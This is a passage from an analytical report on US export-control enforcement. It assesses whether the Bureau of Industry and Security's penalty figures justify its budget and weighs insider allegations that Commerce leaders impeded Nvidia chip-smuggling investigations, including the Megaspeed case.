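Peters supported his request for money by telling Congress that the bureau "generates far more in fines, forfeiture, and restitution than it costs". The only cost he gave was the $87 million for his own office. The $278 million in penalties also exceeded the whole bureau's $191 million budget, but by a much smaller margin.

Most of that money came from two cases, one against the software company Cadence and one over helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. The result is very different without them.

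| Penalties counted, fiscal 2025 | Amount | Per dollar spent on BIS | Per dollar spent on Export Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $278.8 million | $1.46 | $3.20 |
| Without Cadence | $105.0 million | $0.55 | $1.21 |
| Without Cadence or the helicopter case | $34.8 million | $0.18 | $0.40 |

Without the Cadence penalty, the bureau would have cost nearly twice what it collected. In calendar 2024, when its budget was about the same size, penalties totaled $16 million, or about 8 cents per dollar of budget. In 2026, the Applied Materials fine alone exceeded the bureau's entire budget. The ratio of penalties to budget is a poor measure of the agents' work because it changed far more in two years than their performance did.

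It also leaves out costs. Much of the money came from criminal cases, which the Justice Department paid to prosecute. And BIS cannot spend the fines it collects, so Congress has to fund new agents whether or not the bureau brings in more than it spends.

Revenue also doesn't measure how much diversion the bureau prevents, since an officer who finds an empty data centre and stops a $50 million order earns the Treasury nothing. If BIS had to justify its budget by the revenue it brings in, it would have more reason to pursue another large company like Cadence than to spend two years on a shell company with no money. Congress would learn more from the share of checks that uncover a problem, or from the time between a tip and a decision.

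Peters has a good case for more staff even without the argument that fines make enforcement profitable, because eleven officers can't monitor the world's trade in dual-use goods.

### What insiders told reporters

The most serious allegations against Commerce's leaders came out on 3 December 2026, the day Jensen Huang testified to the Senate. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported accusations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler had impeded investigations into the smuggling. The accusations came from four people familiar with the department's enforcement arm, according to Raw Story's summary of the CBS report, *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026).

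Their central claim is that interference from Lutnick and others stalled dozens of investigations in 2025, and that frustrated agents began taking cases to the FBI. One source said there had been "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies. Another official said that inquiries into some high-volume chip exporters "just went away". A former official said that agents "were not empowered" to enforce the law fully.

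The sources are anonymous, and the accusations differ in how directly anyone could check them.

| Allegation | Basis | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick and others interfered with dozens of investigations | Unnamed insiders, CBS | Lutnick's spokesman: "completely false" |
| Cases shrank after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Huang | One unnamed source, CBS | Nvidia did not respond to CBS |
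| Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day | One unnamed source, CBS | Nvidia did not respond to CBS |
| Staff had to send all requests about Nvidia through Kessler | Bloomberg report | Commerce has not said who gave the order |
| Teter emailed agents about a live case, citing Kessler's permission | *New York Times* report | A Commerce official said Kessler told the agents to go by the book |

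Emails, calendars and phone records could confirm or refute most of these claims. The most important claim, that there was "interference", is also the vaguest, because the word could mean anything from an order to close a case to repeated requests for more briefings.

Two and a half weeks earlier, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had reported related complaints from former officials, who described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and failures to act on evidence of smuggling. People who have left an unhappy workplace may be more willing to talk and more inclined to think the worst of its leaders. A chaotic department could also lose cases without anyone intending to protect Nvidia.

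The insiders cited Super Micro as a case that agents had to take elsewhere. A former law enforcement official told CBS that Export Enforcement opened it, and that agents don't normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up". Prosecutors still charged three people in March 2026, and the bureau names itself as a co-lead investigator, so any attempt to stop the investigation failed. A small agency might also want the FBI's help with a multibillion-dollar scheme that ran through several countries.

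### The Megaspeed inquiry

In summer 2025 Singapore detained Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, and Teter called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played a role, according to Bloomberg reporting that Raw Story summarises. In the weeks after the call, BIS staff had to route every request concerning Nvidia through Kessler. It was still unclear in November who had ordered this, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026).

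Teter emailed the agents directly in August 2025, writing that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the *New York Times* account of what followed. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly in handling the case. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

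The *Times* account doesn't establish that Nvidia's lawyer got the investigation stopped, though the order of events suggests it. The Justice Department requested the pause and then ran a criminal inquiry, which is a greater danger to Megaspeed than a civil one. Prosecutors often ask a civil agency to pause its work to avoid disturbing their witnesses or evidence. Kessler's written reply also counts in his favour, but the agents had already documented Nvidia's approach, and an official in his position would have been unwise to write anything else.

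In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, whom they called its chief executive. They said the Justice Department then took the lead. They mentioned neither Teter's email nor a pause.

Their account makes it harder to explain why Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List sooner. Investigators sometimes keep a suspect off the list to avoid alerting it, but Megaspeed knew about the investigation by June 2025. Commerce did not list the company for another 17 months, during which Megaspeed imported more Nvidia chips into Malaysia. The Justice Department may have had other reasons to wait, such as keeping witnesses cooperative or seeing where the new chips went. A lack of money is an unlikely reason,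 because listing a company costs very little once agents have investigated it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and President Trump have both commented on the delay. Bessent said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen", meaning that the decision belonged to Lutnick's department. Three days later Trump defended Lutnick but said, "He might have delayed it." Both remarks appear in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), an online log of allegations involving public officials. Trump's remark does not confirm a delay, but he had no obvious reason to make it if he thought there had been none.

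According to the same log, Singapore asked for American help with its own inquiry in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance". This could have happened because the bureau was understaffed, because its leaders wanted the matter dropped, or because the Justice Department was protecting its evidence.

### The department's reply and Peters's position

Commerce says it has been enforcing its rules aggressively. In their joint statement, the two departments pointed out that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Those charges are evidence against a general policy of protecting smugglers, but they do not address the insiders' complaint about investigations that never led to charges. The difference between six and "50 or 60" does not show how many cases leaders blocked, because many investigations end without charges for ordinary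 reasons and some may still be open.

The departments also claimed an 18-fold increase in penalties "over the Biden administration", which is wrong. The bureau's annual report compares 2025 only with 2024, and in 2023 the Biden administration fined Seagate $300 million, almost as much as the bureau's total for 2025.

Peters's role in these events is unclear. He was still a nominee when senators considered him in June 2025, and he was running Export Enforcement by the February 2026 hearing. So he wasn't in charge for at least the first half of the year in which the insiders say cases stalled. CBS's headline refers to unnamed "deputies", and Peters works under both Lutnick and Kessler, but no insider is reported to have accused him by name.

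He told Congress that the volume and complexity of violations "plainly outpace our current resources", and he credited Lutnick's leadership for stronger enforcement. If leaders had blocked dozens of cases the year before, as alleged, he left out a large part of the explanation. He may not have known, or may have disagreed with the agents about why those cases ended. Congress could ask him how many investigations involving Nvidia chips were open when he took office and how many when he testified.

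### The inquiry in Congress

Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then withdrew. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling". *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Scott threatened to compel Lutnick to testify and issued orders to preserve documents covering Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. Lutnick then agreed to testify on 17 December.

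Lutnick's new date is for a sworn, transcribed interview, which CNBC reported would take place behind closed doors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*. Some news stories incorrectly call it a hearing. Committee staff can press him for longer than senators usually can in a hearing, but the public may have to wait for a transcript, if the committee releases one.

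House Democrats are also examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chip exports. That would be a different motive from helping Nvidia or easing trade talks with China, and no evidence for it has become public.

Other lawmakers want to go further. Republican senator Thom Tillis requested a vote on a subpoena for Lutnick on 3 December, Political Wire reported. According to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026), Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz suggested that the House Judiciary Committee start examining in January whether anyone at Commerce had committed "high crimes", a constitutional ground for impeachment. Democrats take control of both chambers that month, so they will then be able to issue subpoenas without Republican support.

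Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, said on 6 December that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reported that lawmakers had raised the possibility of taking export controls away from Lutnick, removing him or withholding money from his department. A White House official said that Trump "maintains complete confidence" in Lutnick.

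Withholding money would be risky because, if Peters and Kessler are right about staffing, the bureau would pursue fewer smugglers, regardless of who was to blame in 2025. Congress could instead fund the officers and require the department to report when a political appointee closes or delays a case.

### Which explanation fits

A lack of money best explains the bureau's long-standing weaknesses, such as having few officers abroad and making very few checks before shipment. Gina Raimondo complained about the budget in 2023, before any of the accused officials took office.

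A lack of money is a weaker explanation for a sudden halt. The bureau's funding was roughly flat between 2024 and 2025, while indictments for all kinds of export crime rose by nearly half. If agents were overstretched, cases involving guns and aircraft parts should have slowed too. The comparison isn't conclusive, because many of the 2025 indictments came from work in earlier years, and the office could have lost experienced agents without losing any funding.

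The shortage could still have forced managers to choose between cases. As an invented example, sixty complicated chip cases that each occupied two agents for a year, at $300,000 per agent with support, would cost $36 million, or about 40% of Export Enforcement's annual budget. A manager short of money could reasonably drop the weaker cases, but would normally keep the most serious ones and would have little need to route every request about one company through the head of the bureau.

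The routing order and the delay in listing Megaspeed are better explained by deliberate restraint than by a lack of money, since neither saved much. Leaders may have held back without meaning to obstruct enforcement. They may have wanted to stop several offices from sending Nvidia overlapping demands, to avoid disturbing a criminal case, or to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. BIS stopped adding Chinese companies to the Entity List during the trade talks, so its leaders had a reason to go slowly other than favouring Nvidia.

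The agents' decision to approach the FBI fits both explanations, because the FBI has more people and does not answer to Lutnick. Kessler's request for 300 more officers also fits both, because even an official trying to suppress investigations could safely ask for more investigators if he could decide which cases they pursued.

The department's case files should help distinguish between the two explanations. They would normally record when each investigation opened and closed, who approved the closure and why. If staffing was the problem, the closed cases should involve many products, and the closures should follow resignations or warnings about workload. If leaders were protecting Nvidia, most of the closed cases should involve its chips, and the closures should follow meetings or calls with its executives.
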